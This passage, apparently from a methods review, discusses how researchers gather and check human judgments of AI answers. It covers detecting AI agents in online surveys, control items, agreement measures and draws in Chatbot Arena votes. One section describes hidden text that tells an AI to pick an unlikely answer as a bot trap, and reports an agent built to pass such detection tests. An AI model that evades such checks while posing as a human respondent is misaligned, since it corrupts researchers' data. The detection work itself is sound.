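An AI agent that completes a whole survey is a different problem from a person who consults a chatbot. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also distinguish an agent that completes a survey when given a link from one that maintains a platform account and avoids detection over many studies. They point out that Westwood demonstrated only the first kind. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

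Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught more people than agents, which is why the human comparison was necessary. Five tests worked well, and an ordinary attention check was not among them. The five were:

- typing patterns, such as unnaturally even keystrokes
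- questions that are easy for AI but hard for people
- invisible text telling an AI to choose an unlikely option
- invisible text telling an AI to write an unlikely response
- reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector

The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the five checks as possibly AI. That was 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of Prolific workers and 41% of Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch. The rates on five other platforms were between 9% and 20%. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. The online failures could include people who pasted text or looked things up, as well as AI agents.

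*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, looked specifically for AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Gordon attributed the flagged responses to old-fashioned scripts because they were very poor, whereas AI chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

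Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a pilot, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. A detector that misses 2 or 3% of agents could still get this result, and the pilot used only five AI systems. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the detector. Still, both studies found few signs of agents on Prolific and many more on Mechanical Turk.

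Prolific now verifies workers' identity documents, screens workers before they join and gives researchers double their money back, as credits, for submissions by AI agents. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the refund covers only submissions that Prolific's own bot check flags, so a researcher gets nothing for an agent that the check misses. The study must also run on one of a few supported survey tools, so a study that uses a custom page for dragging answers into order could be ineligible.

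Researchers can add their own defences. Analysing typing patterns was the most effective single test. Workers who rank answers type nothing, so the form could ask them for a one-sentence reason for their first choice. It could also contain invisible text telling an AI to rank the nonsense answer first. Neither defence will catch every agent. An expert who knew the first four tests, and could practise on them, built an agent that passed them every time. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. That expense is a deterrent, but cheaper AI would weaken it, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

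### Control items for relevance

None of these filters measures whether a worker can distinguish an irrelevant answer from a weak one, which would require control items with both kinds of failure. *RANKGEN* describes a way to build similar items, although Krishna and colleagues used them to train a computer system rather than to test workers. They paired the true continuation of a passage with two kinds of wrong continuation. The first was another passage from the same document, which was fluent and often on a similar subject but did not follow. The second was machine-written text that did follow from the passage but could contain repetition or invented facts.

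For the wine-stain question, a screening test could use three kinds of material:

- **Fluent off-topic answers.** The lamb answer is too easy to spot. A good answer to "How do I store a wool jumper over the summer?" is better, because it mentions wool jumpers throughout and says nothing about stains.
- **Weak on-topic answers.** "Wash it" is relevant, however little it helps. Researchers should take most of these from the AI systems they plan to study, since workers are more likely to skip a relevant answer if it is poor.
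- **Batches with nothing relevant.** The storage answer, the lamb answer and the paragraph on shearing sheep would show whether workers leave slots blank when they should.

Even careful people make mistakes on the first kind. Freelancers identified the true continuation of a book passage 94.5% of the time when the alternative was a random passage from the same book. Accuracy fell to 82% when the researchers chose passages that their own system had misjudged. Researchers should therefore test control items on several people with time to read them properly, and drop any they disagree on. The bleach answer should be a control item only if the instructions specify how to treat bad advice.

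A screening test needs separate pass marks for accepting on-topic answers and rejecting off-topic ones. With a single combined score, a worker who accepts every answer for ranking would get 80% on a test with 16 on-topic answers and 4 off-topic ones, despite getting all 4 off-topic answers wrong.

### Estimating the two error rates

The control items provide the two error rates needed to correct a blank rate: s, the chance of skipping a relevant answer, and f, the chance of ranking an irrelevant one. Suppose every answer has an available slot, every slot is optional, and a worker leaves 3 of 20 weak on-topic answers blank and ranks 2 of 20 fluent off-topic ones. The table shows the resulting estimates with 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. It also shows the results for 12 workers who make errors at the same rates.

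| | Relevant answers skipped (s) | Irrelevant answers ranked (f) |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 3 of 20: 15% (5% to 36%) | 2 of 20: 10% (3% to 30%) |
| Twelve workers, independent errors | 36 of 240: 15% (11% to 20%) | 24 of 240: 10% (7% to 14%) |
| Twelve workers, errors that cluster by worker | 15% (9% to 24%) | 10% (5% to 18%) |

The first row shows that 20 items give little information about one person. The third row is more realistic than the second, because some workers make many more mistakes than others. If the correlation between one worker's errors is 0.1, the 240 judgments contain as much information as about 83 independent ones (240 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)). Adding workers would therefore help more than adding items for the same workers. Giving every worker the same few control items creates a similar problem, because one confusing item can mislead the whole group.

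Researchers should estimate these rates from fresh control items mixed into the main task, because the test used to select the workers will make them look too accurate. Suppose every candidate makes errors on 20% of items, and researchers accept those who get at least 16 out of 20 right. About 63% of the candidates will pass, and their average error rate on the test will be about 14%. These workers were only luckier than the others, so their error rate in the main task will return to 20%. Control items also show whether workers become careless once they have the job.

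The control batches must use the same form as the main task. The 10% in the table applies only if every slot is optional. It would badly understate f on a form that requires a first rank even when no answer is relevant.

### Whether screening manufactures agreement

A screening test can remove workers who disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones. In the summary study, 112 workers passed the attention check but differed from the researchers' ratings more than once. Some may have misunderstood the task, but others may have had a different and defensible view of what makes a good summary. Removing these workers partly explains the agreement of 0.53 among the final eight.

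In the wine-stain example, suppose 40 of 100 candidates consider the bleach answer irrelevant and the other 60 consider it relevant. Two candidates picked at random will agree about it roughly half the time. If the screening test counts "relevant" as correct and removes everyone who disagrees, the remaining workers will agree completely. The researchers might then report that nobody found the bleach answer irrelevant, even though 40% of the original candidates did.

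Filtering workers after they have submitted their answers can have the same effect. Zhang, Mille and colleagues also applied a statistical method called MACE to the 276 unscreened workers. It estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers, without knowing which are correct. As they raised the minimum competence score, the share of workers who remained fell from 19% to 8%, and those workers' agreement with one another rose from 0.38 to 0.75. There was no clear sign that the selected workers agreed with the experts, since the correlation was 0.10 and its interval was almost as wide as before.

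The usual reply is that raters need a shared definition, or their verdicts can't be combined. Two people who disagree about the bleach answer may differ only in what they take "relevant" to mean. A written rubric can settle this. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked evaluators to score statements about differences between two sets of texts as relevant, indirectly relevant or irrelevant to a stated goal, and gave an example of each. They judged truth separately. If the goal is to compare the writing style of good and bad essays, "the good essays got higher marks" is true but irrelevant.

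The reply is convincing when researchers want to diagnose an AI system, because they need to know how often it fails by a fixed definition. It is much weaker when they want to know how many users would find an answer irrelevant. The disagreement is then part of the result, so a test that removes it gives the wrong answer, no matter how clear the rubric is.

In either case, researchers can teach the definition first and then test workers only on items that are clear under it. They can also screen for diligence with a test on a different subject. In the cattle study, workers who had passed the easy test were more accurate on the hard task than unfiltered workers, even though the test had no questions about mounting. A careful-reading test about train timetables might also exclude careless workers without favoring any particular view of the bleach answer. Researchers could then give some of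 the main task to workers who had passed only that test, and compare their blanks with those of workers who had also passed the relevance test.

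## Whether raters agree, and whether they separate relevance from quality

Researchers usually defend human judgments by showing that raters agree. Low agreement may mean that raters are careless, confused or answering different questions. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that their judgments are correct. Studies of crowdworkers and search engines suggest that raters can distinguish some qualities of an answer, but few of these studies included enough irrelevant answers to test whether raters separate relevance from quality.

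### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most answers deserve the same verdict, because two raters who click "relevant" every time without reading will agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers find the expected disagreement by pooling all the verdicts and calculating how often two drawn at random would differ. Alpha is negative if raters disagree more often than that. Suppose two raters judge the relevance of ten answers and disagree about two of them.

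| | Mostly relevant answers | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say relevant | 8 | 4 |
| Both say irrelevant | 0 | 4 |
| Raters disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Simple agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Alpha | −0.06 | 0.62 |

When most answers are relevant, two verdicts drawn at random differ only 19% of the time, so raters who disagree about 20% of the answers do no better than chance. Random verdicts differ 53% of the time when the answers are mixed, so the same 20% disagreement is a good result there.

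Alpha can handle several raters, ordered scales and missing verdicts. But if researchers use optional slots and code the blanks as missing, the calculation ignores them, and a rater who rejected four answers can appear to agree perfectly with one who ranked all five.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. If one rater orders the wine-stain answers as good, adequate, bleach, lamb, nonsense, and another swaps the adequate and bleach answers, they agree on nine of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Swapping two neighbours lowers tau by 0.2 wherever they are in the list, whereas rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Neither measure accounts for the acceptability threshold.

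High agreement between raters can mean little when the answers hardly vary. In *ragR*, a study of an AI question-answering tool, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two people rate 90 answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators judged how well each answer addressed the question, separately from whether it was correct, and gave the same rating to 89 of the 90. But every question was answerable from its source, and for two of the three texts both annotators gave every answer full marks. The result shows that people recognise relevant answers when almost all the answers are relevant, but not that they would have caught an irrelevant one.

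The tool's AI judge matched the annotators on 80% to 90% of answers. For the *Alice* questions, however, the annotators marked down only a few answers, and the judge marked down different ones. Their agreement on a chance-corrected score similar to alpha was −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

### Agreement without validity

A judgment is valid if it measures what the researchers want to know. Raters can agree closely and still give invalid judgments, for example if they all respond to the tone of an answer instead of its content.

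*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives evidence that tone has this effect. The researchers varied the assertiveness of AI-generated answers and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted which errors people marked. People's overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. If a confident tone persuades every rater that the bleach answer is sound, alpha will be high even though following the answer would ruin the jumper.

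Ratings with low agreement can still be useful. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 58% of pairs, for an alpha of only about 0.16, but the majority vote of five raters will be right 84% of the time. Researchers can therefore compare whole systems even when agreement is too low to judge a single answer.

### A large test with crowdworkers

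In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested crowdworkers as evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from them. They collected 1,806 responses on 301 topics, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Prolific workers compared pairs of responses to the same topic. There were 65 topics with six responses each, which makes 975 pairs, and 377 of these also appeared in reverse order, bringing the total to 1,352 items. Five workers judged each item on seven questions, producing 47,320 judgments. They could answer neutrally on every question except overall quality.

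The table shows agreement on each question before and after the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter of workers. It also shows how closely judgments on each question tracked those on overall quality.

| Which response... | Alpha, all workers | Alpha, after removals | Tau with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
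| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| explains things more in detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | – |

Average alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.41 when the researchers removed the weaker workers, and to 0.48 when they also dropped 290 items on which most questions had no majority verdict. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the researchers decided whom to remove using MACE, which favours workers who agree with one another. Dropping the items that people disagreed about also raises agreement.

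Some evidence suggests that the dropped items were too close to call. Three of the researchers judged 30 of them, and their agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.03. They also chose the neutral option more often than the crowdworkers, who tended to avoid it. Forcing raters to choose between near-equal answers probably lowers agreement as well as hiding ties.

Workers agreed less when they scored responses one at a time. They rated 47 responses on four-point scales, and with weaker workers removed as before, alpha was 0.21, about half the figure for pairs. The test was small, but the result fits the common complaint that people use scales differently.

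The order of presentation made little difference. If workers had tended to favour the response on the left, they would have agreed more with others who saw the same order than with those who saw the reverse. Average alpha was 0.18 and 0.20 for the two orders separately and 0.18 for both combined. Workers agreed equally well in the first and second halves of a 25-minute session, so tiredness didn't seem to matter either. These results may not apply to ranking 13 answers, which requires workers to remember much more.

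### One impression or several judgments

A rater who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The average correlation between the seven questions was 0.37, but it would have been close to 1 if a single impression had determined every verdict. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that workers could tell the dimensions apart.

Workers' verdicts on which response covered more aspects had a correlation of 0.57 with their verdicts on which was more detailed, but only 0.18 with their verdicts on which was easier to follow. A low correlation alone doesn't prove that workers judged two qualities separately, because careless clicking also lowers correlations. But workers agreed with one another about equally well on all three questions, so random errors can't explain the gap. They must have judged readability at least partly separately from coverage.

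It is harder to tell whether raters separated relevance from quality. Of the seven questions, "Better answers the query" is the closest to relevance, and it had the strongest link with overall quality. A halo effect could explain this, but so could a reasonable judgment that a response's quality depends mostly on how well it answers the question. The wording also doesn't distinguish irrelevant answers from weaker ones, since the good wine-stain answer "better answers the query" than the adequate one even though both are relevant. And because people and GPT-4o wrote each response specifically for its topic, probably few were irrelevant.

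GPT-4o, which also judged some of the pairs, separated the dimensions less well. The average correlation between its ratings on different dimensions was 0.74 when it answered all seven questions at once. This exaggerates the contrast with people, because the researchers used a correlation measure for GPT-4o that usually gives higher numbers than tau. Asking GPT-4o each question separately raised the correlation to 0.81, whereas *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that separate tasks help people judge the dimensions more independently. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

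A direct test would make an answer irrelevant without changing anything else about it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* used this idea as a quality check, according to Prolific's *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, by including answers that the same AI model had written for a different prompt. Raters who judge each property separately should mark more relevance errors in these answers but no more formatting errors. The rate of formatting errors stayed about the same, which suggests that an off-topic answer doesn't make raters mark more errors of every kind. The lamb answer poses the reverse problem, because its good prose might make raters overlook its irrelevance. Researchers could test this by giving raters polished and clumsy versions of the same off-topic answer and comparing how often they call each irrelevant.

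### The same person, three days later

Some disagreement between raters comes from individuals judging the same answers differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with pairs of answers to questions that participants had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's personal details. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

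| Original preference | Same side on repeat | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The test is very small. The Wilson intervals treat the 75 judgments as independent, but only ten people made them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Strong preferences seemed more stable than slight ones, as expected, but with so few comparisons, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance.

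Some of the 24 mismatches may not have been reversals, because participants who called the answers "about the same" the second time also counted as inconsistent. On the other hand, people could be less consistent on ordinary pairs, since the researchers had chosen pairs with large differences. Some participants may also have remembered their first verdict.

If 68% is roughly right, it limits how much agreement researchers can expect between raters. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. Two reports from the same person on the same pair will then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will reports from two people with identical tastes. Researchers who find agreement at that level therefore can't assume that their raters have different opinions.

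In response, the researchers trained and tested their model on only the strong preferences. For rankings, giving workers a few batches twice would show whether they put the acceptability threshold in the same place each time. The threshold could be more or less stable than the order of the answers.

### When "relevant" and "best" disagree

Search-engine researchers have long had to decide whether to ask people which pages are relevant or which page is best. MS MARCO, a widely used test for search systems, uses a relevance label in place of a label for the best answer. For each question, taken from users of Microsoft's Bing, an assessor looked at ten passages and marked one that contained an answer, or occasionally more than one. The test scores systems by how high they rank the marked passage, although nobody seems to have asked the assessors to pick the best one.

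Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, suspected that search systems were finding better passages than the marked ones. They tested this with 6,980 questions and a system that had fallen to 30th place on the test's leaderboard. The system's first choice differed from the marked passage on 5,112 questions. For each of these, Mechanical Turk workers saw both passages and picked the one that "best answers the question". The workers preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time.

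For the other 1,868 questions, the system's first choice was the marked passage, and workers preferred it to the system's second choice 65.7% of the time. This suggests they were not just choosing at random or favouring unmarked passages.

In one example, someone asked for the steps of a waltz. Both passages were relevant, but the marked one explained a diagram that readers couldn't see, and the worker preferred the one that described the steps in full. In another, the question was "what is ladder move". The marked passage was about climbing the career ladder, while the worker preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a programming language for industrial machines. Either passage could be irrelevant, depending on what the person meant.

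The distinction changed which search systems looked best. For 500 questions, Arabzadeh and colleagues had workers compare the top passages from 12 systems and made the winner the new correct answer. They then scored 16 systems against the old and new labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65, so about 99 of the 120 pairs of systems kept their order. Most of the important changes were near the top. A hypothetical system that always put the old marked passage first would have scored a perfect 1 on the old labels but 0.33 on the new ones.

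Workers still had to pick a winner in every pair, so these choices don't show how often both passages were irrelevant. The researchers checked for relevance only in control pairs, which matched a marked passage with an obviously off-topic one, and excluded workers who failed any of them.

Some earlier work let raters reject pages as well as compare them. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages compared search results two at a time. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could press a "Bad" button for any page that was clearly irrelevant, was spam or had failed to load. The form never showed that page again, because the researchers assumed that nobody would prefer a bad page to any other. That assumption saves a lot of work, but it wouldn't hold for a rater who ranks the harmless lamb answer above the harmful bleach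 answer.

After correcting for chance agreement, assessors were roughly as reliable at rejecting pages as at ranking them. When one assessor preferred a particular page, another agreed 75% to 77% of the time. When one marked both pages as bad, another did so only 57% of the time. But chance agreement on "both bad" was much lower, because assessors gave that verdict in only about 7% of cases. Subtracting chance agreement in the same way as alpha does gives scores of about 0.53 for "both bad" and 0.55 for picking the better page.

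The six assessors were specialists, so crowdworkers may not do as well. The button also covered three different problems, and assessors presumably agree more easily that a page failed to load than that it is irrelevant.

In *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008) let assessors mark single pages as not relevant, then left every pair of irrelevant pages out of the scoring. This is sensible for measuring how well a search engine orders pages. But if every page for a query is irrelevant, the query doesn't affect the score, so the engine isn't penalized for finding nothing useful.

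Their assessors also disagreed with older relevance labels for the same pages, partly because the instructions had changed. For the older labels, assessors had looked for home pages that could serve as gateways to a subject. Under the new instructions, any page with information about the subject could be relevant.

### Asking raters to name the reason

A rejection is more informative if the rater has to explain it. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to check AI-written explanations of why one argument was better than another. Workers who rejected an explanation had to mark it as either "invalid" or "repetitive". Invalid explanations were incoherent or gave no real reason, such as "argument 1 is more convincing than argument 2". Repetitive ones only restated the argument.

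| Stage | Alpha for accepting or rejecting | Alpha for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 examples | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 20 more, with revised guidelines and fewer workers | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Final 270 explanations | 0.76 | 0.71 |

At first, workers agreed moderately well about which answers to reject but poorly about why. The researchers then rewrote the guidelines and removed workers who had failed hidden test questions. Because they made both changes together, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

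Some distinctions are difficult even for screened workers. In a later task, workers who had passed a qualification test agreed very well on whether an explanation pointed out weaknesses in the losing argument (alpha of 0.82), but alpha was only 0.31 on whether an explanation contained anything new. Without the qualification test, alpha was below 0.2 for both questions.

A ranking form could use this idea by asking raters who leave a slot blank to choose a reason: none of the remaining answers address the question, they are relevant but too poor to rank, or the rater can't decide between them. Researchers would need to pilot the wording, since unreliable reasons would add little to what the blanks already show.

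### Ratings, rankings and the trouble with averages

Ratings let raters reject every answer, and they also scale well. Fifty answers need 50 ratings but form 1,225 possible pairs. The main annual machine translation competition moved from rankings to scores from 0 to 100 in 2017, partly because the scores measured how good a translation was as well as whether it beat the others.

However, people may be slower and less consistent when they rate. In *Here or There*, ratings took a median of 6.3 seconds, against 2.9 for choices between two pages. Preferences inferred from the ratings agreed only 66% to 67% of the time, though this treats equal ratings as coin flips. But Arabzadeh and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 100,000 document pairs that found no clear advantage for pairwise choice over ratings.

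Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging even careful ratings can reverse a rater's preference. A five-point scale forces raters to round. For example, a rater who privately values answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 might round up to the next whole number.

| | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, true value | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
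| System B, true value | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| System A, rating | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| System B, rating | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The rater gets more value from system A, but system B has the higher average rating. This reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart. Gaps this small are common when researchers compare a new system with the best existing one.

Averaging scores across raters can also hide which system most of them prefer. Suppose two raters each score system A at 55 and system B at 50, while a third scores A at 20 and B at 80. System B wins on average, though most raters prefer system A. That is fair if the third rater cares much more about the difference, but not if they just use more of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales with examples of the best and worst possible answers, so that all raters use the same endpoints. This can work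 for translation, but stories and advice have no single best answer to use as an example.

Ninety crowdworkers rated stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Their ratings recovered only two of the five results the researchers expected. Asking each worker for the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than the other recovered all five.

The evidence against ratings is weaker than it looks from that score. In two of the three failures, workers rated the larger model higher, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third, they rated the largest model above the human writers. The researchers had expected no preference because earlier work had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. But readers can prefer one text to another without knowing who wrote it.

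The objection also applies to rankings. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a system would win most comparisons if it gave slightly better laundry advice nine times out of ten but recommended bleach on wool the tenth time. In their own method, raters estimate only how likely one system is to be better, so a rater could be 90% sure that system A is better than system B while finding both useless.

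Researchers can still use ratings to count failures. If 30 of 100 raters say an answer doesn't address the question, researchers can report 30% without assuming that the steps on a scale are equal.

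## Draws and rejections in live comparisons of chatbots

Public comparison sites collect millions of votes on AI answers from people no researcher has recruited, paid or screened. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor writes a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it side by side, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the chatbots' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can take part as often as they like, but votes count towards the public ranking only if the voter couldn't see the names.

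These voters are volunteers, not crowdworkers, and they know what their own questions mean. Someone who types "what is ladder move" knows whether they are asking about careers or ladder logic, but a crowdworker would have to guess. However, researchers can't easily check the votes. There are no control items, and Lee (2026) found in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that almost every vote on a given pair of chatbots concerned a different question, so a vote usually can't be compared with another on the same question.

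Since April 2023, Chatbot Arena's voters have had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site doesn't define "bad". When it was called LMArena, it told users only that they might find that both responses "aren't up to your standards". Someone who asked about the wine stain could press "both are bad" whether the two answers were about roast lamb or recommended bleach. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, Scale AI's rival site has a "both good" button instead of "tie", which voters could also use for two poor answers.

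### Easy questions produce more draws

Comparison sites turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model or with systems such as Elo, which comes from chess. After each vote, Elo changes a chatbot's rating by K × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. If chatbot A is rated 1100 and chatbot B is rated 1000, A's expected result is 0.64. With K set to 32, a draw lowers A's rating by about 4.5 points and raises B's by the same amount. The draw counts as evidence that the two are closer than their ratings suggest.

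Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw often reflects the question rather than equal ability. For example, two chatbots of very different ability can both name the capital of France. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: about 106,000 comparisons of text chatbots, 24,000 of chatbots that search the web, and 30,000 of chatbots that can interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

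They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. Accuracy improved when they left the ratings unchanged after a draw, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was small, ranging from 0.5% to 3% across four rating systems. For example, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on the search data rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, which suggests that draws were making the ratings worse.

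The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, which are the most objective. The gap between the chatbots' ratings hardly affected how often draws occurred. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, draws occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

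### What the draws contain

Tang and colleagues use a single label, "draw", and don't say how they coded "both are bad". Two other studies count draws and "both are bad" separately. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the Chatbot Arena log from May 2023 to August 2024. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used an early release of the search data and kept only single-question conversations.

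| Votes | Tie | Both are bad | All draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 1,795,852 votes | 18.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| Search Arena, 5,103 votes | 20.5% | 11.4% | 31.9% |

Tang and colleagues' draws probably include both labels, because only the combined figures fall between 30% and 40%. If so, nearly half of the draws in their text data may be rejections.

That matters because their explanation, that both chatbots succeed on easy questions, applies only to draws between good answers. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters rejected both answers 14.7% of the time on easy questions in English, compared with 17.2% on all questions in English, so the extra draws on very easy questions are probably ties between good answers. Hard questions may have fewer ties but more rejections, and these could cancel out in a combined count. This could be why Tang and colleagues found no clear difference in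 draws among the harder questions.

Researchers who distinguish ties from rejections ("both are bad" votes) score them in different ways. Chen and colleagues counted each tie or rejection as half a win for each side when they calculated ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry for a later set of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but a rejection as 0, the same as a loss. Suppose two equally good chatbots meet 100 times, with 32 wins each, 19 ties and 17 rejections. Each scores 50 if a rejection counts as half a win, but 41.5 if it counts as a loss. The lower figure is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot succeeds, but an analyst who assumes that the two scores add up to 100 would give the other chatbot 58.5 and conclude that it is much better.

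Which draws researchers count as ties can also change a study's results. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that when voters picked a winner between two versions of the same chatbot, they favoured the better one more heavily than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When the researchers counted every draw as a tie, the votes were as one-sided as the model would predict for a score gap 21% larger, and this figure rose to 43% when they counted only votes for "tie".

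A forum post, *Human level representation?*, suggests counting "both are bad" as a win for a human over both chatbots. This is similar to treating the option to stop as another item in a ranking, and it would give the ratings a zero point. However, a voter who rejects two answers hasn't seen a human's answer and might have rejected that too.

### Whether draws mean that chatbots are equally good

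Lee found that ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, which seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. In pairs with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one answer or the other), the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

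The two analyses measure different things. Lee calculated one tie rate for each pair of chatbots from hundreds of votes, which averages out differences between questions. Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where the question can easily matter more than the chatbots. They also measured closeness by overall ratings, whereas Lee used the two chatbots' head-to-head results.

Lee's pairs were also much less evenly matched. In a typical pair, the stronger chatbot won about 82% of the decisive votes. In Tang and colleagues' text data, the rating systems picked the winner of a decisive vote only about 61% of the time, which suggests that most of the gaps were small. Small gaps should hardly affect the number of draws, even under the standard theory. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, both of which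 predict more ties as scores get closer. In one of them, Davidson's model, chatbots with worths a and b draw with this probability:

Chance of a draw = ν√(ab) ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

The number ν sets how common draws are overall. If ν is 1, a third of votes between equal chatbots are draws, and the model predicts the following:

| Stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes | Draws |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% |
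| 61% | 32.8% |
| 82% | 27.8% |

A study of chatbots in the first two rows would find almost no link between closeness and ties, but adding the third row could reveal a clear link. This doesn't explain everything, because ties fell faster in Lee's data than the formula predicts. If equal chatbots tied 21% of the time, the formula predicts ties about 17% of the time when one chatbot has an 82% share, but the observed rate was 11%.

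Rejections may explain some of the remaining difference. Lee doesn't specify whether the Chatbot Arena tie rates include "both are bad" votes, but the rates are low enough that they may exclude them. How often voters reject both answers depends on how good the chatbots are, as well as how close they are in quality. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters rejected both answers 20.4% of the time for the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third. If rejections add 17 percentage points to every pair's draw rate, a fall in ties from 21% to 11%, or about a half, becomes a fall in draws from 38% to 28%, or about a quarter.

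Bakshi and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the findings. Counting both labels as ties, they found that versions of the same chatbot tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated chatbots. The pattern mostly held even when the score gaps were similar. Chatbots whose answers used similar wording also tied more often. Voters may therefore declare a draw when two answers look alike, which can happen because the chatbots are similar or because the question has a short, factual answer.

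A single draw is weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good, because the question may have caused it. A high rate of draws over hundreds of varied questions is better evidence, if researchers have excluded the rejections.

### How many votes a comparison needs

Lee gives a rule for the number of decisive votes needed to show that one chatbot is better than another:

n ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ²

δ is the chatbot's win rate minus one half. The 2.63 comes from a standard formula, (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 4, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. If a chatbot wins 56% of decisive votes, δ is 0.06 and the comparison needs 2.63 ÷ 0.0036, or about 731 votes. Halving δ to 0.03 quadruples that to about 2,900. A 200-vote study that finds no difference between such chatbots has therefore not shown that they are equal.

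The rule doesn't count draws. If 35.7% of votes are draws, as on Chatbot Arena, researchers need about 1,140 votes to get 731 decisive ones. They need the most decisive votes to compare closely matched chatbots, which also tie the most in Lee's data.

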